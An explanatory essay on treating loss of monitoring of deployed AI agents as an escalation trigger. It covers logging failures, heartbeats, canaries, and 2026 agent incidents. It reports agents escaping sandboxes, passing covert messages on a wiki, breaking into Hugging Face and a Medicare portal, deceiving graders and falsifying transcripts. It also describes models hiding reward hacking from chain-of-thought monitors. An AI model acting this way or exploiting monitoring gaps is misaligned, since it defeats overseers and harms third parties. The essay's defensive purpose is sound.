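# Loss of monitoring as a trigger for escalation in deployed AI systems

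## Monitoring, escalation and harm: the terms and the question

A deployed AI system is one in practical use, such as answering customers, reviewing code, sorting insurance claims or paying bills. The organisations that run these systems monitor them because tests before release cannot fully show how they will behave in use. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), point out that those tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that a model may behave differently when given the same input twice.

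A loss of monitoring is a period when a system keeps acting while some or all of its monitoring is absent, incomplete or untrustworthy, for example because a disk fills up or a connection drops. Whatever the system does during that period are its unobserved actions. The question is whether a loss of monitoring should be enough on its own, when nobody has seen any harm, to justify interrupting a manager, restricting the system or switching it off, or requiring its operator to tell an authority.

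In this invented example, a company uses an AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks on its own by operating other software, to handle its invoices. The agent takes 600 actions an hour and may make payments up to a set limit without approval. One afternoon, from 14:00 to 16:00, its log and monitor receive no data. The agent keeps working as usual and takes 1,200 actions in those two hours, and nobody has complained.

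### The parts of monitoring

Rao and colleagues use "monitoring" for any measurement of a system in operation and sort it into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure keeps working, how people fare with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the rules, and how it affects society. Checking whether the log is arriving at all falls mostly under infrastructure, which made up a smaller share of the workshop remarks and papers they collected.

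Monitoring here means everything that lets people or programs see what a deployed system is doing. Telemetry is the continuous stream of measurements and events that a running system sends out, such as the invoice agent's actions per minute or its error rate. A log is a time-stamped record of what the system did (which invoice it opened, which account it paid), kept so that someone can reconstruct events later. A monitor is a program, often itself an AI model, that checks the activity and flags or blocks what looks wrong. Human reviewers look at what the monitor has flagged and sometimes at a sample of the rest.

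The consequences depend on which of these fails. The invoice company lost its monitor and its log at once. If it had lost only the monitor, it could have found the bad payment in the log that evening, and with only the log missing, the monitor could still have blocked the payment.

Monitors usually come in layers. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, slower and more thorough monitors that examine whatever the classifiers flag, and monitors that periodically review the accumulated logs. The log reviews cannot detect anything if the logs are empty. People also report incidents themselves, in addition to sorting alerts. The paper cites an analysis of failures in generative AI cloud services in which humans, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents.

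Monitoring is of little use if the overseer has no means to act. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, and argues that overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise a problem and have enough control to do something about it. Control over an AI agent may mean a switch that halts it, or the power to withdraw the credentials it uses to log in to other systems. But participants at a NIST workshop in May 2026 warned that an agent with access to several tools and connected services can carry on after its operator has isolated a single host, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

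Losing monitoring removes understanding of the system but often leaves control of it intact. At 14:30 the invoice company can still switch its agent off, but it has no reason to do so based on the agent's conduct, so the case needs a rule.

### Who holds which record

The pieces are rarely all in one place. The developer builds the model, the deployer puts a system built on it into use, and a cloud host may run the machines for either of them. The company in the example is the deployer. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive of the security company Mitiga says that when a vendor hosts an agent, the vendor usually has the agent's trajectory, the step-by-step record of its work, while the customer has the audit logs of its own identity provider, cloud and business software. He wants companies to rely on the logs of the systems the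 agent acts on, because the agent does not write those logs. His firm has a stake in that advice, but his reason for it is still sound. The invoice company's bank will have a record of every payment that left the account that afternoon, but not of why the agent made them or what it wrote to suppliers.

Each party therefore has only a partial view even when its monitoring works. Sidhu and colleagues conclude that no single actor can see every sign of harm. Rao and colleagues report from earlier research that a model's developer does not know how people are using the model unless a deployer monitors the use and passes the information on. One organisation can therefore lose all its monitoring without another noticing. The developer's servers may hold every request the invoice agent made to the model during those two hours, but the company's access to them depends on the contract. Participants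 at the May workshop asked for stronger contract terms on matters including vendors' responsibilities and the duty to notify customers of incidents.

The party responsible for an AI system is not always the one with the most evidence about it. *AI risks and incidents*, a web page of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy states, summarises the OECD's accountability principle: those who deploy AI must be responsible for the proper functioning of their systems. That puts the first duty on the invoice company, which may well have the less complete record.

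Sometimes the developer and deployer are the same organisation, as when an AI company uses its own models to work on its own code. This counts as deployment too. Rao and colleagues date the post-deployment period from when a system enters "at least partial working operation in production or application". They do not mention internal use, but an agent that edits a developer's live software fits that description even if no customer can buy it. Internal use also leaves all the records with one organisation, so no customer or vendor can notice a gap in them.

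A system kept in-house can still have effects outside the company. The TechRadar article counts roughly 30 accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or evaluation, which four leading AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026. About half of the incidents reached an outside party. An agent in daily internal use has at least as many routes to the outside as those agents had.

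### Incident, hazard and near miss

Most official vocabulary for things going wrong with AI starts from harm. The OECD's definitions have become the common reference, and Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set them out. An AI incident is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

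- injury or harm to people's health;
- disruption of the management and operation of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of the laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

An AI hazard is defined the same way, except that the event only has to be one that "could plausibly lead to" such harm. Perset and Aranda count near misses, events that could have led to an incident, as hazards. They also count financial harm as harm to property, so their scheme can cover the invoice agent.

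Suppose the agent paid a forged invoice at 14:20. That is an incident, whatever its size and whether or not anyone knows about it. If the bank rejected the payment because the account number was invalid, it is a near miss and therefore a hazard. Perset and Aranda note that smaller incidents can accumulate into a serious one. The payment limit does not prevent this, because it applies to each payment rather than to the total.

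It is harder to say whether the log failure is itself a hazard when no bad payment has resulted. Perset and Aranda include elements of a system's "operating context" among possible hazards, and an agent that spends money with nothing in place to catch its mistakes seems to fit that description. However, the log failure does not itself make any payment wrong, and if every fault that removes a safeguard counts as plausibly leading to harm, the category will soon include many routine IT faults. The answer must depend largely on what the agent can do. Losing the log is more likely to count as a hazard if the agent can move money than if it drafts letters for a clerk to sign.

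Sidhu and colleagues find that definitions of "incident" differ on whether harm must have occurred. The OECD and most lawmakers require it, while others, including the public AI Incident Database, also count near harm. A newer American definition does not require harm. In October 2026 NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train and evaluate highly capable agents. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* gives the central term as "SI control incident" (SI is short for super intelligence), which means that an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. Examples include unauthorised financial transactions.

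Whether a loss of monitoring is a control incident still depends on what the agent did. It isn't one if the log server crashes by itself, but it could well be if the agent shuts off its own log without instruction. An outside observer at 14:30 may be unable to tell which happened.

All these definitions classify events by what happened, but the people on duty have only what they know, and they can easily mistake "no known harm" for "no harm". *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) lists this mistake among the standard faults of incident statistics, where analysts treat sparse or missing data as an absence of harm. The framework lets analysts abstain and label the trend unclassifiable. An engineer with a running agent doesn't have that option, because even leaving the agent alone is a decision.

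### Three decisions

People who disagree about whether a loss of monitoring should be a trigger often have different consequences in mind. One is escalation, which means following a preset rule to treat the matter as more urgent or pass it to people with more authority inside the organisation. Another is stopping the system or restricting it, for instance by preventing an agent from making payments while still letting it read invoices. The third is reporting, which means notifying an outside body, such as a regulator.

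The literature does not always distinguish between these. Gaube and colleagues list halting a process and escalating a decision as the same kind of intervention. This is reasonable for their purpose, but for suppliers, a stopped payment run is very different from a phone call to the finance director. The distinction between acting and reporting is clearer. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident response as containing, mitigating and recovering from an incident in real time. It defines incident reporting as formally notifying a designated authority afterwards, within a fixed period. The slides also warn against assuming that a duty to report can replace the ability to respond.

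The three decisions burden different people in different ways. An alert takes up staff attention, which is scarce. Sidhu and colleagues describe the burden of checking large volumes of alerts by hand. Stopping the invoice agent delays payments. A report requires legal work from the company, may harm its reputation, and takes the authority time to read. So a finance director can, without contradiction, want a call within minutes of the log stopping and think it absurd to tell a regulator about a full disk. Someone else might leave the agent running so that suppliers get paid, and still want an authority to receive a yearly count of such gaps.

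The October 2026 practices are a real example of this unbundling. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies ask operators to have shutdown policies for monitor outages and tampering, without mentioning harm as a condition. They also ask operators to confirm that monitors and logging work before restarting an agent. Reporting control incidents and near misses to the government is voluntary, except where existing law requires it.

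*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats how far a risk has materialised, how the authority enforces reporting and what happens after a report as separate features of a reporting system. A state could make reports of harmless events voluntary, or require them without penalising what is reported.

### The example at 14:30

The invoice agent has taken 300 actions after half an hour without monitoring. We assume that someone has noticed the gap by then, though they might not have.

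Under a harm-based rule, staff act once they know of harm or have evidence of it. No supplier has called and the bank has raised no query, so the rule requires no escalation, restriction or report. Unless a complaint comes in, that will still be true at 15:00 and at 15:59. The company's own two best sources of evidence have failed, and until they are working again, staff depend on outsiders to alert them to harm.

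A harm-independent trigger is a rule that calls for escalation or reporting when a stated condition holds, whether or not anyone knows of harm. In this example, the condition is that the agent is acting while neither its log nor its monitor receives anything. That has been true since 14:00, so the rule applies in full at 14:30. The required response depends on the decision the company has attached to the rule. If the rule covers only escalation, someone calls the finance director and the agent keeps paying invoices. The company could attach a restriction or a report to the same condition.

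A defender of the harm-based rule will answer that the 300 actions were very probably as routine as the 300 before them, and that a company that interrupts its payments whenever a log is blocked will pay its suppliers late and learn nothing. The defender may well be right about this afternoon, but nobody at the company can check that at 14:30. If the agent keeps running until 16:00, it will take another 900 actions that nobody can check.

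## How monitoring is lost and how the loss is noticed

The example is optimistic because someone at the invoice company had noticed by 14:30 that the log and the monitor were receiving nothing. Some failures stop the data altogether, so anyone who looks at the right screen will see them, but others leave the screens looking normal for weeks.

### When the records stop arriving

An agent's records usually pass through several programs before anyone can read them. One program on the agent's machine records each action, another sends the records over the network, and a third stores them where the monitor and reviewers can read them. If any of these programs crashes or loses its connection, new records stop reaching the monitor and reviewers. The agent keeps working, because actions such as paying an invoice don't depend on these programs.

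Expired credentials have the same effect. The sending program identifies itself to the storage service with a password or certificate. Many of these expire after a fixed period, after which the service rejects every record. The agent uses different credentials at the bank, so its payments still go through. When storage fills up, some systems discard new records, depending on their settings, which leaves a visible gap. Others overwrite the oldest records, so the log can look healthy in the afternoon even though the morning's records are being lost.

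Partial failures are harder to notice than total ones. Rao and colleagues list fragmented logging across distributed infrastructure among the barriers to monitoring. According to one paper in their review, communication delays make it impossible to record the state of every agent at the same instant. If a company runs its agent on twenty machines and one stops sending records, the total number of records falls by about 5%, and a period of lower usage could easily cause the same drop.

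A supplier may also refuse to hand over records it holds, sometimes for good reasons. According to a paper that Rao and colleagues cite, activity logs may contain personal data that the supplier cannot legally share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers may also block sharing. For the invoice company, this is in one way worse than a full disk, because it cannot get the data back by repairing its own systems.

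### When the records arrive but reveal too little

To save money, a company may record only a sample of what its agent does. *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) recommends that companies match the detail of their logs to the risk, and points to network security, where teams log perhaps one packet of data in every thousand. That rate is enough to spot changes in traffic volume. At the invoice company, it would record about one action from the two hours, and a forged invoice paid at 14:20 would have a 0.1% chance of appearing in the log. The gap comes from a setting rather than a fault. Somebody chose the setting, perhaps when the agent only drafted letters, and nobody revisited it when the agent began to make payments.

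A monitor can also keep running but stop flagging. This may happen after a supplier updates the model behind the agent, the company gives the agent a new tool that the monitor's rules do not cover, or someone raises the threshold to reduce false alarms. The dashboard then shows no flags, just as it would if the agent had done nothing wrong. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops described the difficulty of keeping up with vendors' rapid releases and making sure that new features could be monitored at all. They also wanted baselines with "deviation thresholds", which would, for example, prompt a check if a monitor that normally flags a dozen actions a day flagged none. Measuring how many bad actions a monitor misses is harder, because someone must independently label which actions were bad. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes such labels as often late, expensive or unavailable.

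Monitoring may fail because human reviewers can't keep up. Suppose the invoice monitor flags 5% of the agent's actions, or 30 an hour, and one reviewer needs three minutes for each. The reviewer clears 20 an hour, so after an eight-hour shift 80 flags are waiting, which is four hours' work. Every program in the chain is working properly, yet a flag raised late in the day will wait until the next morning. Srikumar and Nguyen report that cybersecurity analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. Those figures are for monitoring computer networks, and AI agents could produce more alerts or fewer.

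Reasoning traces can deteriorate even less visibly. Many agents write out their reasoning, often called a chain of thought, before they act, and a monitor can read it for signs of a bad plan. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) cites an experiment by Baker and colleagues on reward hacking, or getting a good score without doing the task as intended. When developers penalised a model for reasoning about reward hacking, the model could learn to hide the behaviour. The trace remains as long and fluent as before but is of little use to the monitor. Baker and colleagues also expect that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep traces useful, which they call a "monitorability tax".

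Traces are still useful. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI found that the models had been highly explicit in their reasoning about attempts to deceive the automatic graders. The experiment shows that a certain kind of training can make traces less informative, but a year later the traces of at least some very capable models could still reveal their misconduct.

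An agent, an insider or an outside attacker may also interfere with monitoring on purpose.

### Heartbeats and the delay before an alarm

The simplest way to detect a broken pipeline is a heartbeat. Because a crashed program cannot report its own crash, the logging program sends a short signal at fixed intervals to a separate machine, which raises an alarm when the signals stop.

Suppose the invoice company sends a heartbeat every 60 seconds and sets an alarm to go off at the third missed beat. If the program fails just after sending a beat, the next three are due 60, 120 and 180 seconds later, so the alarm goes off after three minutes. If it fails just before a beat is due, that beat is the first one missed, so the alarm goes off after two minutes. At ten actions a minute, the agent takes 20 to 30 unobserved actions before the alarm, or 25 on average. In general, with an interval *h*, an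 alarm at the *k*-th missed beat and *r* actions per unit of time, the agent takes between *r*(*k* − 1)*h* and *rkh* unobserved actions.

An alarm at the first missed beat would cut the number of actions to ten at most, but it would produce more false alarms. If the network loses one beat in a thousand, a company that sends 1,440 beats a day will get about ten false alarms a week. Requiring three losses in a row would reduce that to one in roughly 1,900 years if the losses were independent. They rarely are, because a bad connection tends to drop several beats in a row, so the company has to learn its real rate from experience. Even so, three minutes is much better than the half hour we assumed earlier, by which time the agent had taken 300 actions.

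A heartbeat shows only that the program sending it is running and can reach the receiver. If a company attaches it to a program other than the one that carries the records, heartbeats can keep arriving while the log stays empty. A heartbeat also won't reveal a low sampling rate, a monitor that has stopped flagging or a reviewer with 80 alerts waiting.

### Test events, numbered records and outside records

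Planted test events cover more of the monitoring chain than a heartbeat does, but they detect failures more slowly. Once an hour, the company could feed in a fake invoice from a payee on its forbidden list, with the payment system set to reject it, and raise an alarm if no flag appears within five minutes. The test also covers the reviewers if it counts as passed only when one of them has opened the flag. A failure just before a test is detected after five minutes, and a failure just after one is detected after 65. At ten actions a minute, the agent may take between 50 and 650 unobserved actions.

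The larger weakness is that a test covers only the kind of mistake somebody thought to plant. A monitor may catch the forbidden payee every time and still miss a genuine supplier's invoice with one digit of the bank account changed. Reviewers, if not the monitor, also learn to recognise regular tests. According to The Vanguard USA, the voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026 therefore include deliberately attacking the monitors, using both people and AI systems, to find what they miss. The practices also suggest canaries, which are decoys placed where an agent has no reason to go, so that any contact with one shows that an agent has strayed. A canary will not reveal that a monitor has stopped working unless someone deliberately triggers it to check the alarm. OpenAI is adding both tripwires of this kind and automatic probes that regularly check whether its controls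 work.

Numbered records expose losses in transit. If record 4,140 arrives right after record 4,118, the company knows which 21 records are missing. But the gap shows only when a later record arrives. If the log stops completely at 14:00 and returns at 16:00, the numbers won't reveal the loss until 16:00. Heartbeats can reveal it sooner if each one carries the number of the latest record. Whether a gap appears also depends on which program assigns the numbers. If the agent's own software numbers each action as it happens, the sequence will skip ahead when the log returns. If the failed logging program assigns them, it may resume at the next number, and the log will look complete. Numbering also can't reveal an action that never received a number.

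The remaining method is to compare the log with records the agent does not write. If the bank shows 40 payments between 14:00 and 16:00 and the company's log shows none, the log is incomplete, even if its numbers suggest otherwise. The Hugging Face case supports the TechRadar article's advice to trust such records over the agent's own account. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, and the safety group Redwood Research found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). OpenAI says that no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. The two statements are hard to reconcile, and the agents' transcripts alone could not settle the matter.

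Outside records also helped connect the two halves of that case more quickly than either company could have from its own records. OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had left on a third company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own systems were broken into, and that the name of an OpenAI server appeared in its investigation.

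An outside record is useful only if someone reads it and understands what it shows. Fortune (2026) describes how OpenAI's agents used DseWiki, a largely dormant German programming wiki, as a message board for roughly two months. The wiki's edit history held more than 15,000 of their edits. Moderators began deleting pages in June, but it was independent researchers, the Nightingale collective, who reported what the edits were. Outside records also miss anything that never left the company, such as an invoice an agent read and decided not to pay.

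Logs also expire, typically after 90 days according to TechRadar. If a company learns of a problem after that, the system its agent acted on may have already deleted the only independent evidence.

### What companies do in practice, and what it costs

Engineers have used most of these techniques on ordinary software for years, and Rao and colleagues suggest that useful methods for AI may already exist in research that describes them in other terms. In March 2026, after three workshops and a review of 87 papers, they found that the field had no trusted standards for monitoring deployed AI. Participants were often unsure what to measure, and they did not know which commercial tools had been assessed. One said it was unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found an anomaly. This matters for loss of monitoring because an alarm may achieve very little if nobody has planned how to respond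 to it.

In November 2026 NIST published Internal Report 8621 on the May workshop. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, conventional monitoring of networks, devices and user identities may not capture a change in a model's behaviour or an unauthorised action by an agent, so a company cannot assume that its existing security tools will make up for a missing AI monitor. Participants wanted telemetry from the reasoning layer to capture what those tools miss. They also noted that AI outputs vary, which makes an incident hard to reproduce. If the invoice company loses two hours of its log, it cannot rely on feeding the same invoices to the agent again to reconstruct what happened.

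According to MeriTalk, workshop participants also warned that agent failures may unfold faster than people can respond. NIST plans to examine whether its log management guidance needs additions for AI, including on telemetry and forensic evidence, but has set no deadlines. Investigators need prompts, outputs and records of tool use, but these may contain sensitive information that a company would rather not keep. The workshop did not resolve this conflict.

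Cost is the most common reason for incomplete monitoring. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that it would be impractical for a bank that uses agents to sign up new clients to keep and process every model call, reasoning step and tool use. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues said that some organisations avoid monitoring because of its cost. The AI company Anthropic found that real-time classifiers screening for policy violations raised its computing costs by 23%. It later cut the increase to about 1% by running a light check on everything and a thorough check only on what the light one flagged. But if the light check stops flagging, the thorough check will have nothing to examine.

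Full logs also have to be read, which can be expensive. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it was spending over $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of data for past incidents, using around 7,000 dedicated chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Few companies will ever have to spend that much. Sending a heartbeat and numbering the records cost almost nothing, so the expense of full monitoring is a poor excuse for failing to notice that monitoring has stopped.

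### How long the 2026 incidents went unnoticed

The agent incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026 give some idea of how long a problem can last before anyone acts. Each involves a detection delay, from the agent's action until its operator notices, and a disclosure delay, from then until the operator informs the people affected. An alarm for lost monitoring can shorten only the detection delay.

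The best-documented cases come from evaluation and training, so they are limited evidence about deployed systems. OpenAI ran the tests behind the Hugging Face break-in with its production safeguards switched off, to measure what the models could do. In preliminary experiments afterwards, it found that a reviewing model it offers to customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. This is OpenAI's assessment of its own product, but the agents did run with fewer safeguards than a customer's agent would normally have.

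**Hugging Face.** OpenAI's agents were supposed to be isolated from the internet and from one another. By 26 May they had reached the internet through an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they were using the same service as a message board. An internal team observed both at around that time. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the agents' activity had crashed the service, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and rebuilt it. The evaluations resumed on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

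The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July. METR counts roughly 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It discovered its agents' role only on 20 July, nine days after the break-in began, following an alert on the 19th about separate activity against its own infrastructure. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public on the 21st.

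Very little of this involved a working monitor that stopped working. Some monitoring was absent from the start, since OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of reasoning traces on internal coding agents and had not extended it to this kind of research. Other monitoring worked, but people did not do enough in response. The 27 June alert came two weeks before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) interprets the company's report in the same way. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, goes further and criticizes OpenAI for allowing evaluations to continue after both alerts. That is accurate for June but too strong for July, when OpenAI took the service offline before resuming.

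OpenAI believes that its current monitoring of reasoning traces would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may be so, but staff who received an alert in June let the run continue. The company says it responded slowly partly because the behaviour was new and did not fit neatly into its categories of safety or security incident. It now aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The invoice agent would take another 300 actions in that time. METR did not examine how OpenAI detected or handled the incident, so this part of the timeline relies on the company's own account.

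On 19 June Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Services Australia statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing past agent runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*. OpenAI e-mailed the agency on 10 September. It therefore took at most 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to disclose it. The e-mail then sat for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day.

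In this case the record existed, and the review later found the breach in it, but nobody had read it at the time. The agency's own records did not alert anyone either. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's e-mail. He said the disclosure was delayed because the company wanted to understand the facts first. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* also mentions a "Slow Track" in OpenAI's reporting framework for cases that affect third parties, but that track concerns publication and hardly explains a month's wait before a private e-mail.

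Accounts differ on what the agent was for. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls the work an evaluation. The Australian prime minister described a research team using an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. If his description is right, the case comes close to internal deployment.

After a later breach in New South Wales, OpenAI notified the state government within 48 hours. Kwon attributed the speed to real-time monitoring with an alarm for improper internet use, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. By then the company had also decided to notify people before it fully understood an incident. Both changes will have shortened the time to notification, but it is unclear how much each contributed.

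**The police tip and Gemini.** TechRadar gives only brief figures for two other cases. One of Anthropic's models sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic said that it went undetected for 72 days, until about 28 September. It is unclear from this figure whether a monitor was missing, failed to flag the message or raised a flag that nobody read. Google took roughly four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies in May. Google had to notice and investigate the breaches before confirming them, so it is unclear how much of the four months was delay in detection and how much was delay in disclosure. The article discusses both cases among incidents in training and evaluation.

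Lists compiled by security companies have the same limitation. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the vendor Manifold Security counted 59 incidents, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure. The figure is a reason to investigate individual cases, but it does not measure how long the operators were unaware.

An incident at Meta is closer to the invoice agent's situation. Srikumar and Nguyen write that in March 2026 an agent that Meta used internally exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it. They do not explain how Meta noticed, or whether any of its monitoring had failed.

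## What a loss of monitoring implies when no harm is seen

A harm-based rule works only if staff learn of the harm, and at the invoice company they would normally learn of it through the log and the monitor that failed at 14:00. The rule is therefore least likely to prompt a response when the agent is least supervised. This is the circularity argument for a harm-independent trigger.

Fault-detection engineers have an exact version of this idea. *Recent Advances in Fault Diagnosis and Opacity Analysis in Discrete Event Systems* calls a system diagnosable if an observer who sees only part of its behaviour can eventually tell every faulty run from all fault-free ones. If the agent pays a forged invoice at 14:20, the company's log at 14:30 is empty, just as it would be if every payment had been genuine. The difference may eventually show when a real supplier asks for its money, but that could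 take six weeks.

A lack of alerts is reassuring only if misconduct would probably have caused one. Misconduct here means either a harmful act the agent was never asked to do or an attack carried out through it. Suppose one hour in 10,000 contains misconduct, and a working monitor flags 90% of those hours. After an hour without a flag, the chance that the hour contained misconduct falls to about 1 in 100,000. If the monitor is not working, the chance stays at 1 in 10,000, which is about ten times higher, even though the dashboard looks the same.

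Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* by applying eight escalation criteria to ten documented incidents. In some kinds of incident, a developer can see the dangerous event, such as its model helping someone with a biological weapon, but not the harm, which happens outside its systems. The people who could see the harm don't know about the event. If a rule requires confirmed harm, neither side has enough information to apply it. The invoice company has even less information, because it sees neither the event nor the harm.

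### Harm that shows without monitoring

The circularity argument holds only if staff learn of harm mainly through monitoring, and often they do not. Hugging Face, not OpenAI, discovered the July break-in. In the study of cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people reported more than a third of the incidents. *Why digital health fails silently* describes how hospital software hides hazards, but adds that "concealment is not universal" and that staff may notice at once when someone has selected the wrong patient or given the wrong drug.

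The invoice agent could cause both kinds of harm. If it stops paying suppliers, they will call within days. If it sends a supplier's money to a forged account, the supplier will complain once the payment is overdue, perhaps a month later. If it overpays 40 suppliers by 20 euros each, the company loses 800 euros, and few of the suppliers will have much reason to mention it. If it e-mails one supplier's prices to a competitor, that supplier may never find out.

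The argument is therefore strongest when harm is delayed, is spread thinly over many people, or falls on outsiders who cannot connect it to the system. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers and deployers may be unable to detect diffuse harms, which leaves detection to the people affected. Those people may not notice either. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency learned of the breach only from OpenAI's e-mail.

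Even in these cases, the argument shows only that seeing no harm is poor evidence of safety. It gives no reason to think that anything has gone wrong. If it were enough by itself to justify an alarm, it would also justify one about every agent that nobody has ever monitored closely. To decide whether to act, the company has to estimate how likely trouble is and how much harm a response would prevent.

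### An outage as evidence of misconduct

Someone who wants to hide a payment has a reason to disable the log first, so an outage can be evidence of misconduct. Bayes' rule gives its weight:

P(misconduct | outage) = P(outage | misconduct) × P(misconduct) ÷ P(outage)

The vertical bar means "given". Keep the figure of one bad hour in 10,000, and suppose that monitoring fails in 1 of 500 normal hours and 1 of 5 bad ones. All three numbers are invented. Over a million hours they give the following counts:

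| | Monitoring fails | Monitoring works | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with misconduct | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Normal hours | about 2,000 | about 997,900 | 999,900 |

Of roughly 2,020 hours with an outage, 20 contain misconduct, or about 1%. That is a hundred times the 0.01% rate across all hours, but 99% of hours with an outage still contain no misconduct. If monitoring failed equally often in hours with and without misconduct, the chance of misconduct during an outage would stay at 0.01%.

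The result depends heavily on the ratio between the two failure rates, which is 100 here. Economists have measured something similar for air pollution. American states measure their own air quality, and counties that fail federal standards face expensive obligations, but a monitor is typically allowed to miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings each quarter. *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring* (Mu, Rubin and Zou, 2021) tested whether monitors stopped taking readings when local governments expected bad air.

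The economists began with a monitor in Jersey City that had stopped for 13 days around a notorious traffic jam in 2013. Its readings were normally missing on 12% of scheduled days, but on about 40% of days with a pollution alert, a little over three times as often. Among 1,359 monitors, the economists found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. At monitors without this pattern, estimated pollution on the missing days looked similar to pollution on the recorded days.

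Even a ratio above one may have an innocent explanation. Officials at the federal environment agency told Mu and colleagues that local staff might be taking monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. Companies also do maintenance on AI systems when they expect trouble. If the invoice company's ratio were three rather than 100, an outage would raise the chance of misconduct only to about 0.03%.

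According to Intelligent CISO's *Sophos report reveals telemetry gaps in 42% of cyberattack cases*, the security company Sophos once found logs missing in nearly 42% of the attacks it studied, and attackers had disabled or wiped them in 82% of those cases. Attackers therefore removed logs in about a third of all the attacks, so a guess of one outage in five bad hours is not outlandish, at least for human attackers. But a company that loses monitoring needs to know what share of outages attacks cause, and nobody can calculate that without counting missing logs at companies that were not attacked. A later Sophos report, *Nowhere, man* (2026), covers 661 cases and found that the most common reason for missing logs was that they were simply unavailable, not that attackers had removed them. Problems with short retention had doubled in a year, largely because some firewalls keep records for only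 seven days by default, or even 24 hours.

An outage can also increase the risk even when its cause is innocent. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to study areas where air monitors ran on a fixed schedule of one day in six. The air was significantly worse on unmonitored days, because cities knew the schedule and suppressed pollution when the monitors were on. An employee who uses the invoice agent for fraud could similarly exploit an outage caused by a full disk, and so could the agent itself, but only if the employee knew about the outage or the agent could detect it.

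### What an innocent outage costs

Even if a technician later proves that a full disk caused the monitoring outage, the company has lost the chance to interrupt any mistake while the agent was making it. It has also lost the record it would need to reconstruct what the agent did during that time.

*Observability-in-Depth* (Favarò and Saleh, 2014) analyses how nuclear plant operators lose time to intervene. It compares a plant's actual hazard level with the operators' estimate of it. If the actual level rises while the estimate stays flat, operators have less time to act when they finally notice. Favarò and Saleh therefore want operators to monitor the condition of every safety barrier, because a broken barrier may have no visible effect until something else goes wrong.

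At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, acid had eaten through more than six inches of steel in the reactor lid before workers found the cavity in 2002, partly by luck. Only a thin inner liner, not designed for the purpose, was holding back the coolant. The invoice monitor is a barrier like that steel, because payments run just as smoothly without it until a bad invoice arrives.

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a relief valve stuck open while the control room's instruments showed it as closed. The operators cut back the emergency pumps and took about two hours and twenty minutes to understand that the reactor was losing coolant. This failure is more like a monitor that has stopped flagging problems without warning than like an empty log, because anyone who checks the log can see that it is empty.

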